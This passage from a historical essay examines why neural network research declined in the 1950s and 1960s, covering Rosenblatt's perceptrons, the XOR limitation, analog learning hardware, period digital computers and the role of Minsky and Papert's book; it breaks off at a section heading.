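# Why neural networks lost ground in the 1950s and 1960s, and what the book Perceptrons had to do with it

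## Neural networks, digital computers and the usual account of 1969

An artificial neural network is a system of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass signals to one another over weighted connections. Its makers show it examples of a task and adjust the weights, instead of writing out rules. In the late 1950s several American groups pursued such networks as a route to artificial intelligence, in competition with groups who wrote programs for ordinary digital computers. Ten years later the groups writing programs had most of the money and people.

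The usual explanation is *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's mathematical study of a class of networks that they named after the machines of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. On this account, Minsky and Papert proved neural networks useless, sponsors stopped paying, and research stopped until the 1980s. Teachers still pass on a careful version. *Perceptrons* (2024), a chapter of university course notes, presents the theorem that a perceptron cannot compute a function as simple as exclusive-or, and adds that the theorem "led in part to" the first AI winter, a slump in the 1970s.

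The usual account combines several claims, some of which could be true and others false. Minsky and Papert proved theorems about certain machines, and readers can check which machines and tasks the theorems cover. They also gave opinions that went beyond the theorems, and the opinions of prominent critics may have had as much effect as a proof. Reviewers and textbook writers then told a wider public what was in the book, accurately or not. Changes in funding and staffing can be dated, and a book published in 1969 cannot explain why someone left the field in 1965 unless its arguments were already circulating in talks and drafts. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, dates the closure of the controversy, when researchers came to treat it as settled, to the late 1960s and its reopening to the late 1980s. Those dates are equally consistent with the usual account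 and with a decline that began before the book came out.

### The threshold unit

The units in these networks go back to the model of nerve cells in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a neuron either fires or stays silent, so its activity can represent a statement that is either true or false. In their theory, a neuron fires when enough of its incoming synapses are active at once, but a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. The connections between neurons never change.

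McCulloch and Pitts proved from these assumptions that for any logical expression in a certain broad class, there is a net that behaves as the expression describes. One of their examples is an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment and cold if it stays there. They wrote a formula for each sensation and used the formulas to design a net of a few neurons with the right delays between them. The net did not learn any of this behavior. They also remarked that a net with a tape, and the means to scan it and act on it, can compute the same numbers as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. So the theory gave no reason to think that neurons could compute something a digital computer could not, or the reverse.

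Later researchers mostly replaced the absolute veto with weights. A threshold unit in this form takes inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight w₁, w₂ and so on, and outputs 1 when the sum exceeds a threshold θ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

Otherwise it outputs 0. An inhibitory connection is one with a negative weight. McCulloch and Pitts had already proved that inhibition which only raises the threshold gives equivalent nets, apart from timing. With two inputs, weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit computes AND, outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes OR.

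With two inputs, the possible cases are points on a plane, and the equation w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = θ describes a straight line. The unit outputs 1 for every point on one side of the line. A task is linearly separable if a straight line can divide the yes cases from the no cases. With more inputs, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line. A single threshold unit can perform every linearly separable task and no others.

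### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, objected to brain models built in this way. He worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with funding from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). He complained that many of these models were "logical contrivances for performing particular algorithms", and his examples included McCulloch and Pitts's model and one by Minsky. He argued that the connections in real nervous systems are largely random at birth and differ from one animal to the next, with no exact wiring diagram, and that animals retain information as new or changed connections. He therefore used probability theory instead of symbolic logic.

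Rosenblatt used the name "perceptron" for a family of learning networks. The basic member, which Rosenblatt (1961) called the elementary perceptron, has a retina, a grid of points that are each on or off. Fixed excitatory and inhibitory connections run from the retina to a set of threshold units called association units. All the association units connect to one output unit, which outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum it receives. Learning changes only the weights of the connections to the output unit. The Mark I, the hardware perceptron that his group showed to the public in 1960, followed the same plan but had several output units.

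Rosenblatt compared several schemes for changing the weights. In one, the trainer strengthens or weakens the active connections every time a picture is shown, depending on the picture's class and regardless of the machine's answer. He used a small example to show why this can fail. Suppose picture A activates association units 1 and 2, picture B activates units 2 and 3, and the machine should answer +1 for A and −1 for B. If A is shown ten times and B once, unit 2 gains ten steps from A and loses one from B, a net gain of nine, while unit 3 loses only one. The total for B has risen by eight, and if A keeps appearing ten times as often, the machine eventually gives the wrong answer for B. He thought the same would happen to a perceptron learning to tell E from X at their normal frequencies in English text.

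The scheme that works is error correction, in which the trainer changes the weights only when the answer is wrong. If the answer should have been +1, the trainer adds the signals coming into the output unit to that unit's weights. If it should have been −1, the trainer subtracts them.

The task in this example is AND. To keep the arithmetic short, +1 stands for true and −1 for false, as in the 2024 course chapter, and the threshold is treated as one more weight, on an input that is always 1. All three weights start at 0, and a sum of 0 counts as a mistake.

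| Inputs (x₁, x₂, constant) | Wanted | Weighted sum | Correction | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | +1 | 0 | add | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, −1, 1) | −1 | 1 | subtract | (0, 2, 0) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −1 | 2 | subtract | (1, 1, −1) |
| (−1, −1, 1) | −1 | −3 | none | (1, 1, −1) |

A second pass through the four cases gives sums of 1, −1, −1 and −3. All have the right sign, so learning stops after three corrections.

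Rosenblatt's convergence theorem makes this a general rule. If some setting of the weights performs the task, and every example keeps recurring, then error correction reaches such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights. In a 1961 footnote, Rosenblatt conceded that his original proof was not rigorous, shared the credit for the repaired proof with his colleagues Block, Joseph and Kesten, and reported "several logical errors" in a shorter proof by Papert. Papert, Minsky's future co-author, was therefore working on the theory of perceptrons at least eight years before their book appeared.

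Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, called the theorem one of the most often re-proved in the field and hoped that his proof, about two pages long, would be the last. The modern form of the argument starts from zero weights and uses two quantities, R and γ. R is the length of the longest example, treated as a vector. The margin γ measures how far from zero the sums can be kept while all having the right sign. There are ideal weights, scaled to length 1, that give every example a sum of the right sign and of size at least γ.

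1. Every correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of the ideal ones. After t corrections their length is at least tγ.
2. A correction happens only when the present weights give the wrong sign or zero for that example, so it can raise their squared length by at most R². After t corrections the squared length is at most tR².
3. Together these give t²γ² ≤ tR², and hence t ≤ R²/γ².

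In the AND example, R² is 3 and the best possible γ² is 1/3, so the bound R²/γ² is nine mistakes. The run in the table made three. The bound is much larger when the two classes lie very close together, because γ is then tiny. Rosenblatt called his own bounds poor estimates of the number of steps needed.

Training succeeds only if a solution exists or, in Novikoff's words, "if the dichotomy is within the capacity of the perceptron at all". Whether one exists depends on the association units, which learning does not change. Rosenblatt proved that a solution always exists if there are enough of these units. Each possible picture can have its own unit, wired to respond to that picture alone, with its output weight set to +1 or −1 as required. He called this solution uneconomical and of little practical interest. A retina of 20 by 20 points would need a unit for each of 2⁴⁰⁰ pictures, roughly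 a 1 followed by 120 zeros. He also proved that once there are more pictures than association units, the machine cannot make every possible division of the pictures into two classes, and that the chance it can make a randomly chosen division falls towards zero as the number of pictures grows.

He also acknowledged other weaknesses. In 1961 he wrote that the main deficiencies of these perceptrons were that they did not generalize well to new pictures or situations and could not break a complicated scene into simpler parts. The convergence theorem doesn't help with either problem because it applies only to the examples used in training.

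### Exclusive-or, with and without a hidden unit

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A threshold unit that computed it would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each case:

- inputs 0 and 0, output 0: 0 ≤ θ
- inputs 1 and 0, output 1: w₁ > θ
- inputs 0 and 1, output 1: w₂ > θ
- inputs 1 and 1, output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last line. No choice of weights and threshold can therefore satisfy all the lines, so training cannot find one.

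The error-correction rule fails on XOR. Suppose it runs as it did for AND, with the same order of examples and all weights starting at zero. The first case, with both inputs true, should now give −1, and the correction changes the weights to (−1, −1, −1). The machine also gets the next two cases wrong, and the corrections change the weights to (0, −2, 0) and then to (−1, −1, 1). In the last case the sum is 3 when it should be negative, and subtracting the inputs returns the weights to (0, 0, 0). The machine has got all four cases wrong and is back at its starting weights, so it will repeat the same cycle for as long as training continues.

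Adding one hidden unit, a unit between the network's input and output, removes the difficulty. Each input is again either 0 or 1. Both inputs connect, each with weight 1, to a hidden unit with threshold 1.5 and to an output unit with threshold 0.5. The hidden unit connects to the output unit with a weight of −2.

| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
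| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit computes AND, and without the hidden unit the output unit would compute OR. Inhibition from the hidden unit turns the output off when both inputs are on, which is the only case in which OR and XOR differ.

Both halves of this were known in the early 1960s. In the 1961 report, after proving that association units can make any classification possible, Rosenblatt remarked that a machine with its retina connected directly to the output cannot represent every classification, and left the proof to the reader. XOR is the smallest example. His elementary perceptron can learn XOR on a retina of two points, provided that its fixed association units include one for each point and one that responds only when both are lit. He did not count a blank retina as a stimulus. A suitable set of output weights then exists,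 and by the convergence theorem error correction will find one.

The claim that "perceptrons cannot do XOR" is true of a single threshold unit but false of the machine Rosenblatt described. The harder problem is obtaining the useful association unit, which a person or a random process must supply in advance unless the network develops its own. For the network to do so, the trainer must decide which weights inside it to change when the output is wrong. This is the credit assignment problem, which the convergence theorem does not address.

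### What counts as a layer, and what counts as a perceptron

The number of layers in a network can mean different things in the old literature. Rosenblatt counted layers of units, so he called the elementary perceptron, with its retina, association units and output, a "three-layer" machine, although only one set of its weights could learn. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, also counted layers of units, and called a network that maps inputs directly to outputs "two-layer". The other method is to count layers of adjustable weights, which is the better guide to what a network can learn. By that count, a single-layer perceptron has one layer, even if fixed units come before it, and a multilayer network has two or more.

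| Network | Layers of units | Layers of adjustable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs wired straight to the output | 2 | 1 |
| Rosenblatt's elementary perceptron | 3 | 1 |
| Network with one layer of hidden units, all weights trained | 3 | 2 |
| Rosenblatt's adaptive four-layer perceptron | 4 | 2 |

The middle rows are the easiest to misread, because a "three-layer network" of 1961 and one of 1986 can differ in whether the hidden units learn, which is the most important difference. Rosenblatt's group also went beyond one adjustable layer. Kesten (1963) studied the mathematics of a machine with two adjustable layers in *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons*.

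The word "perceptron" also changed meaning. Rosenblatt's general definition covers any network of sensory, association and output units whose connections change with its past activity, including networks with connections inside a layer and feedback from later layers to earlier ones. Minsky and Papert took the name in recognition of his work but used it for a narrower class of machines. Their perceptron computes a number of partial functions of the picture, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It has no loops. They noted that little can be said about such machines in general, since one of the partial functions could itself be the answer. They obtained their results by restricting what the partial functions may examine, for instance to a limited number of retina points. Each of their theorems therefore applies to one of Rosenblatt's networks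 only if that network meets the theorem's restriction.

### Hardware and ways of programming it

The rival of the neural network in most retellings is "the digital computer", which runs together two different things.

In the von Neumann architecture, a computer design named after the mathematician John von Neumann, a processor fetches instructions and data from one shared memory and carries out the instructions in sequence. In a neural network built as hardware, many units work at the same time, and the machine stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections rather than in a separate memory that a processor reads.

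In symbolic AI, a programmer represents a problem in explicit symbols and writes rules for changing one expression into another. Olazaran describes the resulting expression as the solution. For example, a program might hold the statements "if it rains, the street is wet" and "it rains", and derive "the street is wet" by a rule that works for any pair of statements of that form. A neural network instead uses weights set by training.

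"Von Neumann machine" refers to hardware, and "symbolic AI" refers to a way of programming it. The same hardware can also run neural networks. In his 1961 report, Rosenblatt listed digital simulation as one of three ways to study perceptrons, along with mathematical analysis and building physical machines. In a simulation, the computer calculates the response of every unit and connection step by step. Rosenblatt thought that, for the moment, researchers could learn little from physical models that they couldn't learn from the other two methods, though he expected physical models to matter more as the networks grew. He also saw value in symbolic programs. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had written programs that represented human problem solving, and Rosenblatt thought it likely that many of their results would carry over to a perceptron capable of following a program.

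A claim that digital computers beat neural networks can therefore mean either that they ran faster than special-purpose neural hardware or that symbolic programs outperformed trained networks. Evidence for one claim does not support the other. A researcher whose custom-built machine is slower than a computer can move the network onto the computer, but this does not help if the network cannot learn the task. Minsky and Papert made a related complaint that words such as "parallel" and "serial" were used so loosely in 1969 that the machines described in these terms belonged "to mythology rather than science".

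### Dates

- **1943:** McCulloch and Pitts publish their theory of nets of all-or-none neurons.
- **1958:** Rosenblatt describes the perceptron in *Psychological Review*, and the Navy presents it to the press.
- **1960:** Rosenblatt's group gives the first public demonstration of the Mark I.
- **1961:** Rosenblatt's long report sets out the convergence theorem and the limits of the elementary perceptron. Spartan Books publishes it the next year as *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1962).
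- **1962:** Novikoff presents his short convergence proof at a symposium in Brooklyn in April; the printed report follows in January 1963.
- **1963:** Rosenblatt's group issues Kesten's note on four-layer perceptrons.
- **1969:** Minsky and Papert publish *Perceptrons*.
- **1971:** Rosenblatt dies in a boating accident on his 43rd birthday.
- **1986:** Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe a procedure that trains hidden units. The ONR, Rosenblatt's old sponsor, had paid for the technical-report version of their longer chapter.
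- **1988:** Minsky and Papert bring out an expanded edition of *Perceptrons*.

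## What the machines show: analog neural hardware against digital computers

A digital computer stores the weights of a neural network as numbers in memory. Early neural machines instead used analog devices, which represent each weight by a physical quantity that can vary continuously, such as a voltage, a resistance or the magnetization of a metal ring. An analog device can multiply a signal by its weight directly, and thousands of them can do so at once. But engineers had difficulty finding a device that was quick to adjust, held its setting reliably and was cheap enough to use by the thousand.

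### Motors, plating baths and magnetic cores

Rosenblatt's Mark I stored each weight as the shaft position of a potentiometer, a variable resistor, and a small electric motor turned the shaft. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes the machine in enough detail to reconstruct a training session. Its retina was a camera with a 20 by 20 grid of photoresistors in place of film. Each of the 512 association units had its own amplifier, relay, motor and weight potentiometer. When active, it sent its output unit between −11 and +11 volts, depending on the shaft's position. The machine had eight output units but only one adjustable weight per association unit, 512 in all, so an operator who wanted four outputs divided the association units into four groups.

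To correct a wrong answer, the operator closed a switch that fed a voltage back to the motors of the active association units, then took the machine out of its responding state and back every few seconds to check whether the answer had changed. At full voltage the shafts turned about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute. The automatic slide projector allowed between 4 and 60 seconds for each training picture, enough to turn a shaft by 1.5 to 22.5 degrees. Even these small movements could matter, because an output unit could respond to as little as 5 millivolts. Erasing the memory took two stages of about ten minutes each and a short third stage. Letting the weights run down towards zero would have left a trace of the earlier learning, because the motors stalled at low voltages.

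Operators wired the retina to the association units by hand. Each retina point had 20 sockets for excitatory connections and 20 for inhibitory ones, so it could connect to at most 40 association units. Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020), an essay on the perceptron's history, reverses this and gives each association unit up to 40 inputs. When all 512 association units were in use, each could have at most 15 excitatory and 15 inhibitory inputs, because they shared 8,000 sockets of each kind. A program on an IBM 704, a large digital computer, chose the random connections and printed them, one association unit to a page. Hay and colleagues warned that rewiring was costly and slow and wore out the sockets. They worried less about mistakes, on the grounds that random errors would not bias the machine, so if a retina point had no free sockets, the operator was to use a neighboring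 point.

Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff started with a smaller machine at Stanford University. Their Adaline, short for "adaptive linear neuron", was a single threshold unit. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) describes a version whose operator set a pattern on a 4 by 4 array of toggle switches and turned knobs to change the weights. It had 17 weights, one for each switch and one for the threshold's constant input. The learning rule uses the weighted sum itself, not only its sign. Suppose all inputs are +1 or −1, the sum is 0.15 and the wanted answer is +1. The error is 0.85, so the operator moves each weight by 0.85/17, or 0.05, in the direction that raises the sum. This makes the sum exactly 1 for that pattern. Rosenblatt's error correction would have left the weights unchanged because the sign was already right.

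Turning a thousand knobs by hand would have been tedious, so Widrow replaced them with memistors, or resistors with memory. Mind Matters (2026) describes the memistor as a thin pencil lead suspended in an electroplating solution. A direct current through the solution plated copper onto the graphite and lowered its resistance, and a reversed current stripped the copper off. An alternating current could measure the resistance without changing it. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* dates the memistor report to October 1960, four months after the Adaline report. Widrow found that neurons with memistors kept their training for weeks, which was more suitable for a laboratory demonstration than for a product. He then combined several Adalines under a fixed logical rule, such as a majority vote, to make a Madaline ("many Adalines"). Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote in *30 Years of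 Adaptive Neural Networks* (1990) that the hardware version had 1,000 weights, all of them memistors.

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research laboratory in California, used magnetic cores with several holes for the weights of its Minos machines. The sponsors wanted to process military images. According to *Programming Paradigms*, a 1989 column in the magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, optical masks reduced 1,024 image signals to 100 bits before they reached the learning unit. A threshold unit behind the masks needed about 100 weights instead of the 1,024 needed to connect to every signal, but someone had to choose the masks beforehand.

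Rosenblatt's group at Cornell University designed a much larger machine for speech, Tobermory, named after an eavesdropping cat in a story by Saki. *System and Circuit Designs for the Tobermory Perceptron* (Nagy, 1963) describes the first phase of the machine, which was still unfinished. Forty-five filters separate a sound by pitch, and amplifiers compare the filters' outputs in pairs. Eighty delay lines then hold up to two seconds of the results as a pattern of 1,600 bits. This pattern goes to 1,000 association units, each with one weight for each of 12 output units, for a total of 12,000 weights. Nagy called the machine a four-layer perceptron, but it had only one layer of adjustable weights.

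Each weight in Tobermory was the magnetization of a ring wound from thin metal tape. A pulse of 0.2 milliseconds changed the magnetization by one step, and the full range had more than 100 steps. A hundred pulses add up to 20 milliseconds, while a shaft in the Mark I took 16 minutes to make one turn. An active association unit read its weights by sending an alternating current of 100,000 cycles per second through its 12 rings. A magnetized ring distorts the current and produces a weak signal at twice that frequency. The strength of the signal gave the size of the weight, and its phase gave the sign. A wire threaded through the 1,000 rings belonging to one output unit added the signals.

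The weak signal was hard to separate from the strong one. In Nagy's example, 201 association units are active, 100 with weights at the positive limit and 101 with weights at the negative limit, so the answer depends on a single ring. That ring's signal at the double frequency is about a tenth as strong as the original current that leaks from each ring. Because all 201 rings leak, the useful signal is about one part in 2,000. Mary Fuchs of the United Transformer Corporation designed a special filter to extract it. The group used resistors with a tolerance of 5 percent for the plugboard, which needed 20,000 of them, because precision resistors would have cost too much. An association unit could therefore miscount when more than about ten signals competed, though Nagy didn't expect this to affect the answers much.

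The plugboard was easily the most expensive item in Tobermory. It had 48,000 terminals for the sensory signals alone, and the group had to build special equipment to test them. Nagy invited readers offended by its "high price, lack of reliability, extensive set-up time, and general clumsiness" to suggest something better. None of that money went toward learning, because the plugboard carried only the fixed connections, which a simulation represents as addresses in memory.

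### Digital computers from 1955 to 1970

Rosenblatt was simulating perceptrons on a digital computer before he had one in hardware. *Perceptron Simulation Experiments* (Rosenblatt, 1960) describes work done on an IBM 704 since 1957. The perceptron that the Navy showed to reporters in July 1958 was also a simulation, running on a 704 that belonged to the US Weather Bureau. *The New York Times* reported that this computer cost $2 million and that a purpose-built perceptron was expected to cost $100,000.

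The simulation on the 704 was no slower than the Mark I at a similar size. Adding up 30 inputs for each of 512 association units takes 15,360 additions, or 0.37 seconds at the 704's 24 microseconds per addition. Rosenblatt's program had more to do than this, and took about 3 seconds per picture with 500 association units and 15 seconds with 1,000. The Mark I's projector allowed at least 4 seconds per picture. Some later accounts credit the Mark I with the results for 1,000 association units, but it cannot have produced them because it had only 512.

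Digital computers then improved very quickly. The figures below come from the machines' makers, except for the prices of the two large machines, which are approximate.

| Computer | Introduced | Main memory | Time for one addition | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1954 | up to 32,768 words of 36 bits | 84 microseconds (floating-point) | $2 million |
| Control Data 6600 | 1964 | up to 131,072 words of 60 bits | 0.4 microseconds (floating-point) | several million dollars |
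| DEC PDP-8 | 1965 | 4,096 words of 12 bits in the basic model | 3 microseconds (whole numbers) | $18,000 |

Floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions and very large numbers, was slow on small machines such as the PDP-8 because they had to do it in software. But the PDP-8 cost less than a fifth of what the Navy had expected to pay for a perceptron, and a laboratory could use it for other things.

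By the time of Tobermory, analog hardware had no advantage in memory. A weight with about 100 levels fits in 7 bits, so a 36-bit word could hold five. Tobermory's 12,000 weights would have occupied 2,400 words, about 7 percent of the largest memory available for a 704. Analog machines did better on speed when the input arrived continuously, as speech does. Suppose a tenth of Tobermory's association units are active and the machine has to update its 12 sums every 10 milliseconds, the shortest delay in its delay lines. The outputs alone would then take 120,000 additions per second, and a 704 could manage about 40,000. The Control Data 6600, introduced the year after Nagy's report, could do more than 2 million.

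The greatest advantage of digital computers was that researchers could easily change the network. Hay and colleagues described the Mark I as flexible, but only for perceptrons with a single layer of association units that were not connected to each other. Any other design needed new hardware, whereas a computer could simulate it with a new program. Rosenblatt (1963) reported that his group was writing a general simulation program and simulating four-layer perceptrons while designing Tobermory.

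Other fields also moved from analog to digital machines. An ordinary analog computer is an electrical circuit that obeys the same equations as the thing under study, and flight simulators relied on such circuits. *Mark I Preliminary Description*, a manufacturer's account of a flight-simulator computer unrelated to Rosenblatt's Mark I, describes an early example of the change. The Moore School, the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school, took the equations from analog simulators of two fighter aircraft and adapted them for a digital computer, so that engineers could compare the two kinds directly. Sylvania finished building that computer in 1960, and it could run the simulation in real time. Engineers went on using analog and hybrid machines for years, but from about 1965 digital ones took over more and more of their work. An analog neural machine begun in the early 1960s was therefore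 competing with digital computers that would be much faster by the time the neural machine was finished.

By then SRI's researchers also wanted digital simulations. In *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements*, Duda and Nilsson (1965) asked the US Air Force in March 1965 for another year's support for their work on the theory of learning machines. They wrote that the main questions about a single threshold unit choosing between two categories had good answers, but that the theory of networks of such units "remains incomplete, despite considerable effort". Because there were many plausible designs and training rules, and proofs were difficult, they proposed to compare the designs and rules by experiment on one of two digital computers, an SDS 910 or a Burroughs B5000. They described cheap, fast adjustable weights as something SRI had already achieved. They had a reason to stress gaps in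 the theory, since they were asking for money to work on it, and analog work had not stopped, since one of their engineers was working on analog weights as well as digital simulations. But if hardware had been holding them up, a proposal to switch to simulation would have been the natural place to mention it.

### Von Neumann on neurons and computers

In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), the best-known early account of a stored-program computer, John von Neumann described the machine's circuits in terms of idealized neurons. The rivalry between neural networks and "von Neumann machines" would have looked odd at the time. He took the neurons from McCulloch and Pitts and left out complications such as the way a real neuron adds up signals over time. He noted that telegraph relays or vacuum tubes could imitate these simplified neurons.

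Von Neumann arranged them differently from a brain, however. A vacuum tube could react in about a microsecond, and a neuron takes about a thousand times as long. Because tubes were so fast, he preferred to use as few as possible and to avoid doing two operations at once if that meant adding many more. The serial design that later made simulations of neural networks slow was therefore a decision about how to use vacuum tubes and did not rest on a theory of intelligence.

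Von Neumann returned to the comparison in *The Computer and the Brain*, lectures he left unfinished at his death in 1957. He wrote that the nervous system has a "prima facie digital character", meaning that it looks digital at first sight, and the rest of the book qualifies the remark heavily. Triple Ampersand quotes the remark but misreads it as saying that a brain works just like an electronic computer. A nerve pulse is all-or-none, but von Neumann pointed out that nerves often convey a quantity by how frequently they fire, and that chemical processes in the body also play a part. He estimated that such signals are accurate to two or three decimal digits, while computers of the time worked with ten or twelve. He concluded that the brain must use methods that tolerate this imprecision, unlike ordinary step-by-step arithmetic, in which small errors build up.

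He also expected large natural systems to do many things in parallel and large artificial ones to work more serially, because neurons are small and slow while the electronic parts of his day were large and fast. He did not think that one arrangement could always replace the other without drawbacks. A serial machine doing a parallel machine's work needs more memory to store intermediate results. Rosenblatt's simulation of a perceptron on the 704 needed extra memory for this reason.

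Von Neumann and Rosenblatt (1958) had fairly similar doubts about likening the brain to a computer, and both looked for statistical methods that would work with unreliable parts. Von Neumann's views therefore don't support the idea that the inventor of the serial computer had ruled out neural networks.

### A multilayer network on a 1960s computer

Simulating a single-layer perceptron was practical in 1957. To find out whether computers of the period could also have trained a multilayer network, we can consider one with the Mark I's 400-point retina, 25 hidden units and 10 outputs, one for each digit. Every retina point connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to every output.

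- Weights into the hidden units: 400 × 25 = 10,000.
- Weights into the outputs: 25 × 10 = 250.
- Thresholds, which also have to be learned: 25 + 10 = 35.
- Total: 10,285 adjustable numbers.

These fill 31 percent of the largest memory for an IBM 704, at one number per word. A training set of 1,000 black-and-white pictures takes another 12,000 words, at 12 words each, which leaves about 10,000 words for the program.

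Suppose the researcher already has the procedure that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986. For each picture, the program does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to compute the answer, and the same again to correct the weight. On a 704, a floating-point multiplication takes 204 microseconds and an addition 84, which makes 576 microseconds per weight and about 5.9 seconds per picture. One pass through the 1,000 pictures takes an hour and 39 minutes, and 100 passes take 165 hours, or nearly a week without a break.

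On a Control Data 6600, a multiplication takes 1 microsecond and an addition 0.4, so one pass takes 29 seconds and 100 passes take 48 minutes. These times cover only the arithmetic. Moving numbers in and out of memory could easily double them, although the program could save some of that time by skipping the dark points of each picture.

So the network would have fitted in a computer of the late 1950s, but a training run would have occupied a $2 million machine for a week or more. By the mid-1960s, the run would have taken an hour or two on the fastest computer, which few researchers could use.

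### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example of an idea that lost for this reason is neural networks. She points out that researchers had the main algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but most of the field accepted deep networks only in the 2010s, after people began to run them on graphics processors, which were designed for video games and do many multiplications at once. An ordinary processor works through a large network's weights a few at a time, so a researcher who has nothing else may conclude that the idea is hopeless when the problem is the machine. Hooker adds that programming languages such as LISP, designed for manipulating symbols, favored symbolic AI in the same way.

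Her argument partly fits the 1960s. A serial computer is well suited to a program that follows a few rules at a time, but not to one that has to visit 10,000 weights for every picture. Slow hardware would also have discouraged experiment. Anyone inventing a training rule has to try many versions, and at the calculated week per run on a 704, there is time for about 50 runs a year. Special-purpose machines did not solve this problem, because the Mark I was as slow as the simulation and could not train more than one layer.

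However, the argument holds only if a workable idea already existed and lacked only a machine. Hooker's strongest evidence comes from a period when researchers knew how to train hidden units. Rosenblatt and the SRI group had no dependable way to do this, and faster hardware would have sped up their existing methods without solving the credit assignment problem. Better machines might have helped someone find a solution sooner, but that is a weaker claim than saying that a good method failed for lack of a suitable computer.

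Testing a training rule does not require a large network, either. The XOR network with one hidden unit has five weights and two thresholds. At 576 microseconds for each of these seven numbers, a 704 could have gone through the four cases in 16 milliseconds and repeated them 10,000 times in under three minutes. In 2025 a hobby project called Xortran used a FORTRAN IV program to train a small multilayer network on XOR on a simulated PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer, though its programmer had the advantage of knowing the 1986 procedure. In 1957, twelve years before *Perceptrons*, Rosenblatt already had access to a computer fast enough for this experiment, so speed and memory cannot explain why nobody had trained such a network reliably by the time the book appeared.

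## What the training experiments show: one layer learned, several did not

Early neural networks did learn, within limits that their builders measured and published. Rosenblatt tested his simulated perceptrons mostly on telling horizontal bars from vertical ones on a retina of 20 by 20 points. The program treated opposite edges of the retina as neighbors, so a bar that left on one side came back on the other, and each kind of bar had 20 possible positions. With error correction, all ten simulated perceptrons answered perfectly within 300 training pictures.

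Squares and triangles took much longer to learn than bars. Each figure covered 80 of the 400 points and could appear anywhere, which made 800 pictures instead of the 40 for the bars. Rosenblatt attributed the slow learning partly to this larger number and partly to overlap, since a square and a triangle can cover many of the same points, while a horizontal and a vertical bar share only the points where they cross. He also tried drawing each association unit's connections from one neighborhood of the retina, which is closer to the wiring of a real visual system. This didn't help with squares and triangles and helped only slightly with bars.

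The Mark I learned to recognize letters. Rosenblatt describes an experiment in which John Hay trained it to tell E from X while giving it the wrong answer for 30 percent of the pictures, and it still reached 100 percent accuracy. The machine could learn the whole alphabet if each letter always appeared in the same place, but that was about the limit of its capacity. When the trainers added a second typeface, the best score was about 85 percent, and on a task this hard, the machine usually failed to recognize a letter moved from its training position. Its five output units represented each of the 26 letters as a five-digit binary number, and a poor choice of numbers could make the task impossible to learn.

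Olazaran reports that Widrow and his students found an Adaline can learn, on average, about twice as many random patterns as it has weights, so the 17-weight machine could learn about 34. A Madaline had the same capacity per weight. These machines also tolerated damage. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, quotes Widrow's account of the first Madaline, which his group finished the night before a meeting and demonstrated the next day on some very complex patterns. They discovered afterwards that about a quarter of its circuits were faulty, but the weights had adapted around the bad connections.

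### Recognition by overlap

None of these scores shows that a machine had learned what a square is, because a correction made for one picture affects another only through the association units that both activate. Pictures that cover nearly the same retina points activate nearly the same units, so they tend to get the same answer. Rosenblatt called this "an approximation to identity" rather than a recognition of similarity.

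He proposed a stricter test, which he called pure generalization. The trainer shows the machine a square on the left of its retina, then tests it with a square on the right that covers none of the same points. The machine seems to pass when tested only with squares, but the response it learned carries over just as well to a triangle or a blot. This happens because random wiring gives almost any two pictures a few association units in common.

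A fair test therefore needs two classes. Suppose the trainer teaches the machine +1 for a square on the left and −1 for a triangle on the left, with one correction each. If a new square on the right shares ten association units with each old figure, the first correction contributes +10 to the sum and the second −10, so the total is zero and the machine has no basis for an answer. Rosenblatt concluded that an elementary perceptron does not generalize at all in this test if the figures have equal areas and equal training. It could still learn to tell squares from triangles on the right, but only with training there. In his own experiments the training pictures came from every part of the retina, which is why the scores were good.

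### What Rosenblatt and Hawkins said was missing

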